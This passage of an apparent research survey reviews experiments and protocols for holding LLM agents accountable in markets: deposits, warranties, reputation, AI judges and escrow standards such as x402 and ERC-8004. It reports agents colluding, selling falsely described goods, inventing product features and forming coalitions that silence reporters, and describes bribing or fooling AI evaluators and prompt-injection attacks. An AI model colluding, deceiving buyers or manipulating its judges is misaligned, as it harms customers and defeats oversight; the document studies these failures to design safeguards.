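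Collusion fell as the deposit rose, as the theory predicts, but the amounts are harder to explain. Honest robots earned about 7,000 each for about 70 jobs, so the jobs seem to have cost them nothing. Liu and colleagues' general formula would then put the minimum deposit at 50,000. That formula covers the worst case, in which two robots take every job, so a smaller deposit could be enough here. But the theory doesn't explain why one model needed twice the deposit of another when both faced the same gain and the same penalty. A marketplace that set its deposits by testing Gemini would have set them too low for DeepSeek.

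Removing reporters' anonymity from the scheme raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63% to 85%, which makes sense if reporters expect retaliation. Without the reward for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate climbed again once the deposit passed 3,000, reaching 53% at 4,000. This is harder to explain, because an agent that weighs its losses shouldn't become more willing to collude when it has more to lose.

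Liu and colleagues also compare their scheme with two systems that detect attackers, and report that the scheme preserved 100% of normal accuracy on eight benchmarks. They seem to get that figure by assuming that the scheme prevents every attack, an assumption that is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 63%.

The physical trial used two robot arms and a robot car, all controlled by models that can interpret images. Each arm tried to collect as many of the two red blocks as it could. Without the incentive scheme, the left arm offered the car a share of its profit, the car blocked the right arm, and the left arm took both blocks. The car also invited the arms to bid against each other for its help. With the scheme, the models declared that they wouldn't collude, and several looked for chances to report. Liu and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran or how often these behaviors occurred.

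### Warranties that nobody had to offer

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let sellers choose whether to put money at risk. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that sold a low-quality product as high-quality made a profit of $6, compared with $4 for a genuine high-quality product.

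Buyers could rate sellers in both markets, but in one of them sellers could also attach a warranty backed by $8 in escrow. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the warranty, and the seller would then forfeit the escrow and lose $2 overall. Lying under a warranty is not worthwhile if buyers challenge more than one lie in four.

Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 per run (13% of all sales) with ratings alone to 14.0 (3%) with warranties. The buyers' combined gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485.

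The warranties were optional, and buyers had so much money that every product sold, so a seller could lie without a warranty and risk nothing. Fear of losing $8 therefore seems unlikely to explain the sellers' behavior. The published totals also imply that no seller forfeited any escrow, because they add up exactly if each remaining deceptive sale earned the seller the full $6 and cost the buyer the full $4.

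The sellers were instructed to maximize profit, but they also earned far less than they could have. Their budget allowed nine deceptive products a round, which would have made $54, yet they averaged about $12 with ratings alone and $16 with warranties. So GPT-4o was more honest than the theory predicts in both markets, and the warranty option made it more honest still without reducing what a careful liar could earn. The cause is unclear, though perhaps reading about warranties drew the sellers' attention to honesty. The effect may well be real, since Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warranties also reduced cheating by language-model sellers facing human buyers.

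The researchers then let sellers talk to one another and posted bad financial news in their channel.

| News posted to sellers | Deceptive sales with ratings alone | Deceptive sales with warranties |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no channel | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Sellers that received bad news lied less than sellers that received none. The experiment changed both the news and the chance to talk, so either may have caused this. Warranties hardly helped after news of a price war, which Lei and colleagues attribute to thinner profit margins. But the platform fixed all prices, so the sellers' margins and payoffs never changed, and they seem to have reacted to the story itself.

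Each of these averages comes from five runs, and they vary widely. In another set of runs with ratings alone, sellers listed 131.6 deceptive products per run. Those sellers could wipe out bad ratings by re-entering the market with a fresh reputation, and they did so 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. In the theory of reputation, this behavior is why easily replaced names are a problem.

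### Ratings based on unreliable complaints

In Lei and colleagues' experiment, buyers always discovered the true quality of what they had bought. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a platform that has to rely on complaints, some of them mistaken. Thirty merchants, each run by a language model, wrote listings for real products. Each merchant was given some of a product's true features and could add others, including invented ones. Under competitive pressure, the models invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest.

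The merchants had no deposit to lose, but complaints lowered their ratings, and a lower rating meant fewer sales. The platform ignored complaint rates up to about 7.5%, because roughly 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Above that level, the penalty grew with both the complaint rate and the merchant's current rating. A merchant with a perfect rating lost 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest rating for the same excess of complaints, because buyers check trusted sellers less.

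The margin for error protected honest merchants, which kept all their sales. Under the other penalties tested, honest merchants kept only 89% to 96% of theirs. A bond could use a similar margin to reduce false forfeitures, though agents could then commit small breaches without penalty. Models told to exploit the margin invented 47% to 77% of the features they added, far more than the margin allowed, and their ratings collapsed. An agent that was better at calculation could have kept its lies within the margin and avoided any penalty.

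Yang and colleagues tested whether the penalty made merchants more honest by comparing merchants that faced it with merchants whose ratings never fell. Both groups received the same uninformative note at the same moments. The penalty on its own made almost no difference. The penalized merchants could see their ratings fall but kept inventing features at about the same rate.

A different note, shown after a merchant's rating fell, worked much better. It told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have hurt them, but didn't mention honesty. When this note stayed in view for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

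The note worked better than explaining in every prompt how invented features, ratings and sales were linked. Merchants given the explanation often wrote about correcting themselves but still invented about half of the features they added, compared with 6% to 31% for merchants given the note.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were acting out of self-interest, because they became honest only after lying had cost them sales. But Yang and colleagues also found that when they showed a version of the note every round, merchants became honest even if lying cost them nothing. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change. In either case, an operator that wants a penalty to change its agent's behavior can't assume that the agent will connect the loss with what it did.

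The penalty still protected buyers from merchants that kept lying, because badly rated merchants sold less.

### Letting agents choose their partners

Reputation barely helped in the *CoopEval* games, where players couldn't refuse a partner. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents refuse and got much better results. Their 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, some with public-spirited personalities and others with selfish ones. After each meeting, an agent wrote short judgments of its partner and of how it thought others saw it. It then decided whether to deal with that partner again and could pass on gossip.

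The agents faced three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. The second was a voluntary energy-saving program, in which taking part was inconvenient but helped everyone. In the third, an investor handed over money that doubled in value, and the recipient could return less than it had promised. The table shows the share of cooperative outcomes over the last five rounds, averaged across five runs.

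| | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The written judgments accounted for most of the effect. Gossip added little, perhaps because the agents were too polite for it to serve as a warning. In the energy program, where the researchers analyzed gossip, about 90% of it was positive.

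With reputation, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut off those that exploited others, so a bad record meant losing partners. Losing partners this way is closer to how a real market works than *CoopEval* is, and probably explains part of the difference. But Ren and colleagues also asked the agents with the reputation system, and not the comparison group, to reflect on their own conduct after every meeting. The note in Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a prompt can change behavior by itself. A version in which agents wrote the same reflections but nobody could see or act on them would separate the effect of reflection from that of reputation.

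### When one member misbehaves

All these ratings belonged to individuals, but the experiments in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* come closer to group reputation. For ten rounds, eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names divided points between a member of each group. Each agent then had ten points that it could keep or share between one agent from its own group and one from the other, so its stake was the points it could have kept. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and repeated its main tests on three Claude models.

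The models did learn from what their groups had done. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of shared history increased favoritism towards the agent's own group by about 3.5 to 8 points, even towards members the agent had never met. When a scripted history showed their own group favoring the other one, the models favored the other group too. They were copying their group's behavior rather than judging whether its members could be trusted.

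In most models, one member's conduct had little effect on how agents treated the rest of its group. When a member cheated, agents in 14 of the 15 models gave the cheater nothing, but favoritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than a point in 14 models. When a member shared a prize with the group, the amount other members received changed by no more than 0.15 points in all but the two smallest models. The study's explanation is that one act can change an individual's reputation, but agents infer a group's norms from repeated behavior.

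This is fair to the innocent members, but it would make group reputation a weak commitment device. If customers judged groups this way, one operator's theft would do its partners little harm, so they would have little reason to watch it. The experiment measured how agents treated their own group, and outside customers might be harsher. Still, a marketplace that wants members to share the blame should build shared blame into its rating system instead of relying on customers to blame the whole group.

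In 14 of the 15 models, 96% to 100% of agents gave up a point to publicly disown a group member that had cheated. But when the rest of the group excused that member, the share that did so fell to 44% in GPT-4.1, 42% in GPT-4o and 8% in o3. A coalition that defends its members could therefore silence agents that would otherwise object, which would undermine any scheme that relies on members to report one another.

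Repeated misconduct that the group tolerated did more damage. In one script, two members targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. In 12 of the 15 models, the victim then gave much less to uninvolved members as well. The study compared four responses. Fifteen rounds later, victims running GPT-5.6 Terra favored their own group by:

- 2.3 points if nobody had done anything;
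- 6.1 points if the offenders had apologized;
- 6.9 points if the offenders had returned the points they took;
- 9.3 points if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded the offenders.

A reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models, although victims that ran on the stronger models still gave the offenders themselves almost nothing. Compensation from a forfeited bond might therefore restore less trust in a group than condemnation by its members. But a coalition gives nothing up when it issues a reprimand, so it could stage one and carry on as before. Customers would have more reason to believe a group that expelled the offender or paid a fine, but the study didn't test either response.

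The agents in these scripts knew about every offense because it appeared in their logs. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, where responsibility was diffused among the agents, they might not know of any offense to reprimand until a safety lead looked for one. A shared deposit wouldn't assign anyone to look for offenses, so it may work better alongside a safety lead than alone.

### What changes with real money

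None of these agents or their operators had real money at stake. The simulated providers learned to increase a score that included the penalty, so a large enough penalty was almost bound to work. Most language models in use don't learn this way, because nobody retrains them each time their operator loses a deposit. A developer could include forfeitures in training, but the agent would have to commit many breaches to learn from them, which is practical in a simulation but not in a market where each breach harms a customer. Such training also works badly for rare, severe penalties, which the agent may never experience.

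For the language models, the penalty was mostly a description in a prompt. A model may weigh the loss, or it may take the description as a hint that honesty is wanted. Researchers could tell these apart by keeping the wording the same and changing only the amounts, so that a breach is profitable in one version and unprofitable in the other. Liu and colleagues came closest to this by varying the deposit, but they didn't vary the gain from collusion in the same way. If a model is honest only because the prompt suggests it should be, its operator could undo the effect by rewriting the prompt.

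In a real market, the operator would lose the bond, perhaps weeks after the agent had finished its task, and the agent might never find out. To test whether bonds make operators more careful, researchers would have to give them real deposits and let them decide how to supervise their agents.

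## Tests of judging whether an agent broke its terms

Before anyone can take an agent's bond, withhold its payment or lower its rating, someone has to establish what the agent did. Software does this well when a term refers to something computers record. A gateway can compare a web address with its list, a smart contract can read the amount and recipient of a transfer, and a monitor can add up spending and compare it with a cap. But logs don't record whether an agent was negligent. To decide whether the report in the ledger example was careless, an adjudicator has to know what a careful analyst would have asked about the table, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

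### Ways to reach a verdict

The most direct check is to do the work again. This is harder with language models than with ordinary software, because tiny rounding differences can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off. If the provider and the checker share a random seed, over 98% of the tokens match, and the checker needs only 300 tokens to detect that the provider has substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. *EigenAI* (2026) makes the computation exactly repeatable. A committee reruns a disputed job, and the operator loses its stake unless two-thirds of the members get an identical output.

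Recomputing an output shows which model produced it, but little about whether the work was good. The third agent in the ledger example could have run the promised model on the stolen figures, and every rerun would match. A buyer could instead give the job to several agents and compare their results, as AgentCity does. But two good reports won't match word for word, and agents that use the same model may agree because they made the same mistake.

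People can judge whether an agent was careless, but they take time to do it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical dispute over a €340,000 payment that an agent blocked because of an old news record. Three people have 72 hours to rule on it, and according to the log, the agent applied its written rule correctly. The complaint may still be fair, but the fault would lie in the rule. Many jobs are also too small to justify a hearing. *Anduin* (2026) compares evaluation fees and minimums of around $1 with typical payments of $0.01 between agents.

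A challenge period removes the need to pay for a verdict on every job. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the agent posts a stake, and its work counts as successful unless the client objects within a set time and posts a matching bond. People or AI agents judge the case only if the client does both. *Game of Coding* (2026) points out that a blockchain can't distinguish a wrong result from a false accusation. But if the dispute is about a computation, the two sides can find the first step on which they disagree and have the blockchain redo only that step. This method doesn't work for a dispute about negligence, which has no such step. Some designs also allow appeals. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a second committee can cancel a penalty and take the stakes of the first-round members who voted for it.

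### Checking a promise against a log

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* tests how far software alone can get. The scheme covers only objective promises, such as never sending money to a particular account, and leaves out subjective ones, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. A claim works as follows:

1. The provider registers a rule, such as a list of permitted email recipients, and deposits a reserve.
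2. Whenever the agent uses a tool, software records the call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log so far.
3. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim, with the latest fingerprint if they kept it.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the log doesn't match the fingerprint, the user wins.
5. Otherwise, the verifier runs the rule on the log. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

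The fingerprints protect users against a provider that edits its log. In a trial on a public blockchain, the provider deleted the record of a forbidden file change before committing the log. The user's claim succeeded only with the fingerprint.

The researchers tested the rules on logs from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, and a successful attack counts as a violation. In τ³-bench, agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy, and in ClawsBench they do office tasks. Three language models labelled the τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. Two people then checked 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks. They agreed with the models on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. The people found five violations in the ClawsBench runs, and the models had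 found only one of them.

| Benchmark | Violations caught with the original logs | Violations caught with fuller logs | False alarms with fuller logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 399 of 427 (93%) | Not retested | 16 of 194 (8%) |
| τ³-bench | 49 of 274 (18%) | 164 of 274 (60%) | 1 of 53 (2%) |
| ClawsBench | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 51 (10%) |
| **All** | **451 of 709 (64%)** | **566 of 709 (80%)** | **22 of 298 (7%)** |

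The totals make the software look better than it is, because 60% of the violations come from AgentDojo, where many attacks send money or data to a recipient that a simple list can exclude. Many of the customer-service agents' violations involved consent, which appeared in the original logs only as conversation. When the agents had to request approval through a tool that recorded exactly what the customer had agreed to, the software caught more than three times as many violations. Most of the violations it still missed depended on whether the agent had given customers information that came from neither the customers nor the agent's tools.

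In 15 of the 22 false alarms, the user had permitted the action only in ordinary words. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, which wasn't on the approved list. A dishonest user could exploit this by giving an address in a message, waiting for the agent to use it and then claiming the payout. At the overall error rates, if somebody challenged every job, it would take a bond of about $13,800 to deter an agent from breaking its terms for a $10,000 gain. An honest agent would then lose about $1,000 per job on average.

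The researchers also considered nine real incidents. In one, an agent sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after a request for about $320. Under a payment cap, this would have been a violation whether the agent was tricked or made an error. In another, an agent deleted a user's files with a system command. The log would show the command but not which files it deleted. In a third, an agent wrote an article about a programmer, and no rule could determine whether it was defamatory. The scheme also doesn't cover work handed to an agent without such a log, so a coalition could have an unlogged member take the forbidden step.

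### Agreeing on the damage in advance

Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid many arguments by settling the terms before the agent acts. In their example of an agent that deletes database rows, the contract specifies the tables the agent may touch, the backup that would restore them, the evidence that counts, and a formula that calculates a payment of up to $1,000 from lost rows and downtime. The action is compensable only if the contract fixes all of this beforehand.

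If damage remains after the repair, a claim for it succeeds unless somebody posts a bond to dispute it. If the evidence is incomplete, or comes only from the operator, the claim goes to arbitration.

In one test, the software sent nine kinds of faulty claim and one sound claim to the expected routes. But the researchers had written both the software and the expected answers, so the result shows only that the software follows their rules. Two people who independently used the contracts to work out the routes agreed on eight of the ten. In another test, agents worked on a database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, all on the researchers' machine. The evidence came only from the operator's software, so under the scheme's rules any resulting claims would have needed arbitration.

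In simulations, the scheme depended heavily on challengers. Every claim that exaggerated losses failed when somebody checked, but uncompensated losses rose about fivefold when nobody did. Challengers who colluded got 58% of valid claims rejected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, if both sides post equal bonds and checking costs little, a dispute is worthwhile only for a challenger who is more than about 50% sure that the claim is false. Watchers also need to earn more from exposing false claims than they spend on checking. Suppose it costs $10 to check a claim and exposing a false one earns $100. If one claim in 20 is false, a watcher who checks them all earns an average of $5 per check, which is less than the $10 cost. Watching becomes profitable only when more than one claim in ten is false. When false claims are rarer than that, people have little reason to keep watching,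 and somebody may have to pay them a fee to do it.

### AI judges on open-ended work

A language model can read a report and decide whether it is good enough. The judge in CT-Bench did well at this sort of task, but it only had to check moves in a game against a short negotiation. *SoK*, a survey of economic systems for agents (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), set a harder test. Fourteen models judged answers to 120 requests. People had already rated the answers for helpfulness, and by those ratings 48 deserved approval and 72 didn't.

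| Judge | Bad answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

Among these four models, those that approved fewer bad answers also rejected more good ones. If bonds depended on Qwen3.5 9B, an agent would be less than twice as likely to lose its bond for a bad answer as for a good one. By the earlier formula, honest agents would then lose more on average than a breach is worth. These are fairly small models and many of the answers were borderline, so stronger judges on clearer cases should do better. When the decisions were passed to a working escrow contract, it carried out all of them correctly, so it paid for bad answers whenever the judge approved them.

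Larger disputes may be easier for AI judges because there is more evidence to find. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web access on 259 disputes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and holders of a token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the vote in 90% of cases, and GPT-4o in 78%.

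A judgment can match the vote and still be wrong. Bettors traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. Voters decided that the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he wore to a NATO summit were not a suit, and many bettors were furious. Models were also only slightly better than guessing at predicting from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading a contract carefully in advance may therefore not reveal which terms people will fight over.

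Adding more judges helps less than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel provides about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

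More capable models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge failed in the same places.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests using AI judges only for small sums, giving people time to challenge their decisions, or letting the judges pass uncertain cases to a person. The last option works only if the judge recognises hard cases. A market can't rely on disagreement within a panel to flag them, because Kohli's judges were still wrong 9% of the time when they were unanimous.

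### Panels whose members stake money

*TRUST* divides an AI system's reasoning into small steps and sends each one to programs, language models or people, depending on its difficulty. Auditors submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another. On 200 reasoning problems, the panel of auditors was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for an ordinary majority vote and 67.7% for the best single model. With 20% of the votes flipped to imitate corruption, the panel's accuracy fell to 63.4% and the majority vote's to 61.4%.

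In a smaller trial, 15 doctoral students joined the programs and models to check reasoning on ten school mathematics problems. The mixed panel scored 0.89 on a scale that balances missed errors against false alarms, while people working without it scored 0.77. The panel's score fell to 0.40 when the researchers divided the reasoning at arbitrary points. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving each auditor a sensible question.

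These trials tested accuracy, but not whether a stake makes auditors more careful. The payments in *TRUST*'s example may reward carelessness. An auditor earns 6 for a correct vote and has up to a 50% chance of losing 8 for a wrong one. With a 50% chance of the penalty, an honest person who is wrong 30% of the time earns (0.7 × 6) − (0.3 × 0.5 × 8) = 3 per vote on average. *TRUST* estimates that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct. If 80% are correct, an auditor who approves every step without reading it earns 4 per vote on average.

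The paper proposes planting known errors to catch such auditors. In this example, more than one step in eight would have to be a planted error for honest checking to earn more, even without counting the cost of the honest auditor's time.

### Bribed, duplicated and captured judges

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security survey of agent commerce, describes four attacks on evaluators. A provider can bribe an evaluator, fill the pool of candidate evaluators with Sybil identities (fake identities it controls), secretly own the evaluator that judges it, or interfere with the assignment to get its own evaluator chosen. A simple ban on judging oneself doesn't prevent this, because reviewers can coordinate to get around it, which *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found was easy to do in one public registry of agents.

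An evaluator without a bond can lose only its future work, so a new one might accept a bribe of a few dollars to approve a worthless $50,000 job. Sun, Xiong and colleagues show that, with bonds, buying a false verdict costs at least the number of votes needed, times each evaluator's bond, times the chance that a false vote forfeits the bond. If a verdict takes three votes, each bond is $5,000 and half of false votes forfeit the bond, the bribes come to at least $7,500, which is enough to protect a $7,000 job but not a $10,000 one.

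Selecting evaluators at random makes it harder to plant one if the odds of selection depend on money staked instead of the number of identities, because splitting a stake among many names then doesn't improve the odds. However, someone who knows which evaluators were selected can still bribe them before they vote.

Bonds can also make evaluators too strict. If evaluators lose money only for wrongful approvals, they may reject anything doubtful, so honest agents need a way to appeal. An attacker may not need to bribe evaluators if it can write a report that fools the model most of them use, and raising their bonds doesn't make such a report harder to write.

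### Whose bond pays for a group's harm

Adjudicators also have to decide who is responsible, and current tools do this poorly. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 logs of failed jobs by groups of agents, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on 58 of these logs, a language model judging directly named the right agent 53% of the time and the right step 19% of the time. More elaborate methods identified the step more often, but still much less often than the agent.

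Part of the difficulty may be that there is no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such failures often have several valid explanations, and finds that models identify many of them when asked repeatedly. In the ledger example, the theft would not have reached the fund if the first agent had skipped the file, the second had kept the column of sources, or the third had asked where the figures came from. Asking whose different choice would have prevented the harm picks out all three agents.

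Under **individual forfeiture**, an agent that breaks its own terms loses its bond. This is the fairest rule when one agent has clearly broken its terms, and it lets careful operators work with strangers. But it doesn't cover harm from steps that were each acceptable. Mao and colleagues describe trading agents that react alike because they use similar models. Their combined trades can crash a market even when each trade is within its agent's authority, and no individual bond would pay for the damage.

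**Proportional forfeiture** divides the loss according to each agent's contribution. It avoids ruining an operator over a minor lapse, but somebody has to justify the shares, and dividing the loss can weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose the theft does $3,000 of harm and a $1,200 check by the third agent would certainly have prevented it. If that agent's share of the loss is one-third, checking saves it only $1,000, so it doesn't check.

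**Joint forfeiture** makes the members jointly liable, so the adjudicator only needs to establish that the finished work broke the terms. This is often much easier than tracing the cause. If each member stands to lose $3,000, any of them would have reason to pay $1,200 for the check, but each may wait for another to pay.

Errors in naming the culprit affect how large the bonds must be. Suppose one of three agents can gain $1,000 from a breach, and adjudicators discover half of such breaches. Under joint forfeiture, where all three agents lose their bonds, each bond must exceed $2,000 to deter a breach, and each innocent partner loses an average of $1,000 per breach. Under individual forfeiture, if adjudicators name the right agent 53% of the time and otherwise blame one of its partners at random, each bond must exceed about $3,770, and each innocent partner loses an average of about $440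 per breach. Joint forfeiture ties up less money here, but it costs innocent partners more than twice as much and gives them more reason to hide what they know about a breach.

A contract can combine these rules. Individual bonds suit terms that one agent can break alone and whose breach can be proved from a log, such as a ban on opening unlisted websites. A smaller joint deposit could cover promises about the finished work, with a reduced penalty for a member that reports a problem. The operators could agree beforehand how to divide any loss from the joint deposit. The fund would then receive its money without anyone having to find the culprit first, and the operators, who hold the logs, would argue over blame among themselves.

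## Records of systems in use

AI agents can already pay, hire and rate one another through public protocols. Much of this happens on blockchains, so anyone can count the payments and ratings. x402 handles payments, ERC-8183 holds a fee in escrow during a job, and ERC-8004 keeps registries of agents and their ratings. An ERC is a proposed standard for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and both ERCs were still drafts in August 2026.

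### What each protocol enforces

x402 takes its name from web error code 402, which means "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with this code and a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. A third party called a facilitator then checks the signature and sends the payment to the blockchain, without holding any money itself, as Cloudflare explains in its documentation.

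The buyer can sign for an exact amount, for a maximum up to which the seller charges for actual use, or for many small purchases out of one deposit. The maximum is a simple action limit, although the seller does the accounting. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that none of these options cancels the payment if the seller fails to deliver. An exact payment is final, and any refund is a separate payment.

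x402 handled more than 100 million payments in its first seven months, according to *A402* (2026). They came to $24 million, or less than 25 cents each. By May 2026 the total was about 130 million, by the count in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to how many agents are trading, because one operator may control many paying and receiving wallets at once, as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) notes.

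For larger jobs, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose an escrow contract:

1. The client creates a job, names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline, and puts the fee in escrow.
2. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
3. The evaluator approves the work and the provider gets the fee, or the evaluator rejects it and the client gets a refund.
4. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund.

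Once the fee is in escrow, the client can't withdraw it before the deadline. Everything else depends on the evaluator, which can be a program or even the client itself. Neither the provider nor the evaluator posts a bond, and nobody can appeal. If the evaluator doesn't respond, the client gets its money back and may keep good work for free. Crapis and colleagues suggest reputation or staking for valuable jobs but leave both to others. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one developer proposes stakes that bad evaluators would lose, along with random assignment so that clients can't pick a friendly one.

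*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores ratings, and the validation registry is for independent checks, such as rerunning a job. An agent's owner can transfer its identity, so a buyer could acquire a good record along with the agent.

| Protocol | What it enforces | What it leaves to others |
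|---|---|---|
| x402 | The seller can't take more than the buyer signed for | Delivery, quality and refunds |
| ERC-8183 | The fee stays in escrow until the evaluator decides or somebody claims a refund after the deadline | Finding an honest evaluator, appeals and bonds |
| ERC-8004 | Only an agent's owner or operators control its entry, and they can't rate it from their own wallets | Whether reviewers were customers, what scores mean, and bonds |

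All three deal with one agent at a time. Each ERC-8183 job has one provider, for example, and each ERC-8004 rating belongs to one agent. In the ledger example, the fund could hire the three agents through separate jobs, but then each evaluator might see only one step of the work. The fund could instead hire one agent and let it hire the other two, but those two would then have no obligations to the fund.

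### Why ERC-8004 has no bond

A later draft, Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, leaves penalties to whoever runs each validation service. A contributor to its public discussion gives two reasons why the standard has no bond of its own: a simple bond without a way to verify work and settle disputes wouldn't give most applications enough security, and any one kind of bond would suit only some agents. The contributor suggests putting bonds in separate standards or purpose-built protocols.

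The bond formula supports this argument, because no bond is large enough to deter a breach that nobody can prove. But without bonds, an agent can register, collect ratings and find clients with nothing at risk.

Some services do require deposits. AgentChain, by its own account in the same *ERC-8004* discussion, runs computing jobs for clients who pay into escrow. The worker posts a bond before returning a result. If anyone disputes the result in time, the two sides search for the first step on which they disagree, as described earlier. The search takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The loser forfeits its bond to the winner. This process provides the dispute mechanism that the contributor wanted for bonds, but only for computations.

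Sun, Xiong and colleagues survey two other systems with money at stake, Olas and Bittensor. Olas is a registry of services backed by bonds. Bittensor pays for AI work according to scores from validators, and validators with larger stakes have more influence. Under stated conditions, its rules protect the honest validators' share of the rewards, but they don't limit what a coalition can gain by coordinating.

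### Correct software that pays for bad work

The survey covers 12 systems and standards, including the three protocols above. The table shows how many provide each of three guarantees that a bond or conditional payment would need.

| Guarantee | Fully | Under extra conditions | Not at all | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work doesn't pass | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Good work can pass in time | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
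| Others can check how the decision was made | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The extra conditions include trusting a hardware maker or relying on someone to challenge false results. They may be acceptable for a particular job, but the client has to know about them.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues ran the ERC-8183 escrow unchanged to see how failures happen, using a job with a definite answer: computing a document's digital fingerprint. They set up some evaluators to approve wrong answers, reject right ones or stay silent.

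| Who decides | Wrong answers paid | Right answers paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator free to decide as it likes | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Software that checks the answer, started by the evaluator | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same software, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers chose the failures, so these figures don't measure how often evaluators misbehave. They do show that protecting the client isn't enough to protect the provider. A correct check didn't help the provider until the provider could start it. An evaluator could also approve work after the deadline if nobody had yet claimed the refund.

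Honest agents can also be penalized for formatting errors. Eight models calculated the fingerprint correctly in all 64 attempts, but nine of their final answers didn't have the required format. If a contract took a bond for every answer that failed a strict format check, the operators would have lost their bonds on those nine answers.

With x402, who bears the risk depends on whether the server takes payment before or after doing the work. In two tests of the default configuration, the server did the work and then the payment failed, so the seller went unpaid. Taking payment first protected the seller, but in both tests where the service failed, the buyer paid and got nothing. Without an escrow or a similar link between payment and delivery, one side has to trust the other.

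### Who is registered on ERC-8004

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the launch of ERC-8004 in January and February 2026 to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
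| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
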